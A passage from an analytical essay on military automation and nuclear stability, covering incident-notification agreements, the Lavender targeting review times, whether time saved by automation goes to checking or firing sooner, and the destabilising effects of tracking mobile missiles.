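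The value of such a notice depends on how easily a government could fake it. Suppose the neighbour's drone sinks one of the prime minister's patrol boats, and an accident seems as likely as a deliberate attack. A navy that had an accident would report it promptly 9 times in 10, but a deliberate attacker would claim an accident half the time. A report then raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. If the agreement also required supporting data that an attacker could forge only 1 time in 10, a convincing report would raise it to 90 per cent. Silence would also become stronger evidence of an attack, so a navy whose communications had failed might look guilty.

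Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Nobody can see from the outside how autonomous a drone is, and governments will hesitate to share data that exposes a weakness or helps a rival improve its own systems. The 1972 agreement covered conduct that is easier to observe, such as where a gun is pointing.

### When saved time goes into acting faster

The main objection to additive automation is that armed forces may use the time it saves to act sooner or more often. Lavender shows that this can happen. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours, which 40 reviewers working 12-hour days could finish in about two weeks. The software had already saved the labour of compiling the list, and the army could have put some of that labour into review.

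Whether a force uses the extra time to check depends on what it gains by firing sooner. Suppose new software identifies the aircraft in the strait 30 seconds sooner. The officer can use those seconds to check, or the ship can fire while the aircraft is 7.5 kilometres farther away and perhaps still have time for a second shot. A captain who expects an attack will be tempted to fire. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike gains little by launching 30 seconds earlier, so it is more likely to use the time to check.

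A navy could protect the extra time with a rule that the console blocks approval for the first 30 seconds unless the aircraft has fired or the captain overrides the delay. This would also be additive automation, but the delay could lead to the loss of the ship if the aircraft launched a missile that the radar didn't detect.

Even if governments don't use automation to act faster, they may respond to it by giving up other safeguards. Horowitz warns that confidence in a warning algorithm might lead a country to reduce its watch officers, leaving nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did. A better classifier might also persuade a government that it can safely rely on launching its missiles on warning. If it then buys the classifier instead of submarines that could survive an attack, it may have better information but less time to use it. Sankaran quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who said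 "that man is a fool" of anyone promising a totally reliable and safe system for launching on warning.

The other part of the objection is that a tool one side calls defensive may look like preparation for an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists more consistent tracking of an adversary's systems as a possible stabilising effect of AI, while Horowitz lists real-time tracking of mobile missiles as one way AI could undermine stability. Tracking could have both effects. If the prime minister could see that the neighbour's launchers were still in their garages, a satellite alarm would be less frightening, but the same pictures would show where to aim an attack.

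Horowitz doubts that tracking would make a disarming strike practical, because the launchers would move while the weapons were on their way, but the neighbour may not want to rely on that. According to the *Introduction* by Trinkunas and Lin, states that feel threatened this way may lower their threshold for nuclear use, adopt launch on warning or give field commanders advance authority to launch.

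This part of the objection is therefore strongest against tools that locate the other side's retaliatory forces or shorten the time between an order and a strike. It is weak against a lock or veto that affects only its owner's weapons. A classifier that watches for incoming missiles falls in between, since it threatens nothing by itself but could support a faster launch. Schelling's idea of inspection by invitation partly addresses the problem with tracking. During a crisis, the neighbour could let observers watch a few garages it had chosen, which would give the prime minister some evidence that no attack was coming without revealing where every launcher was.
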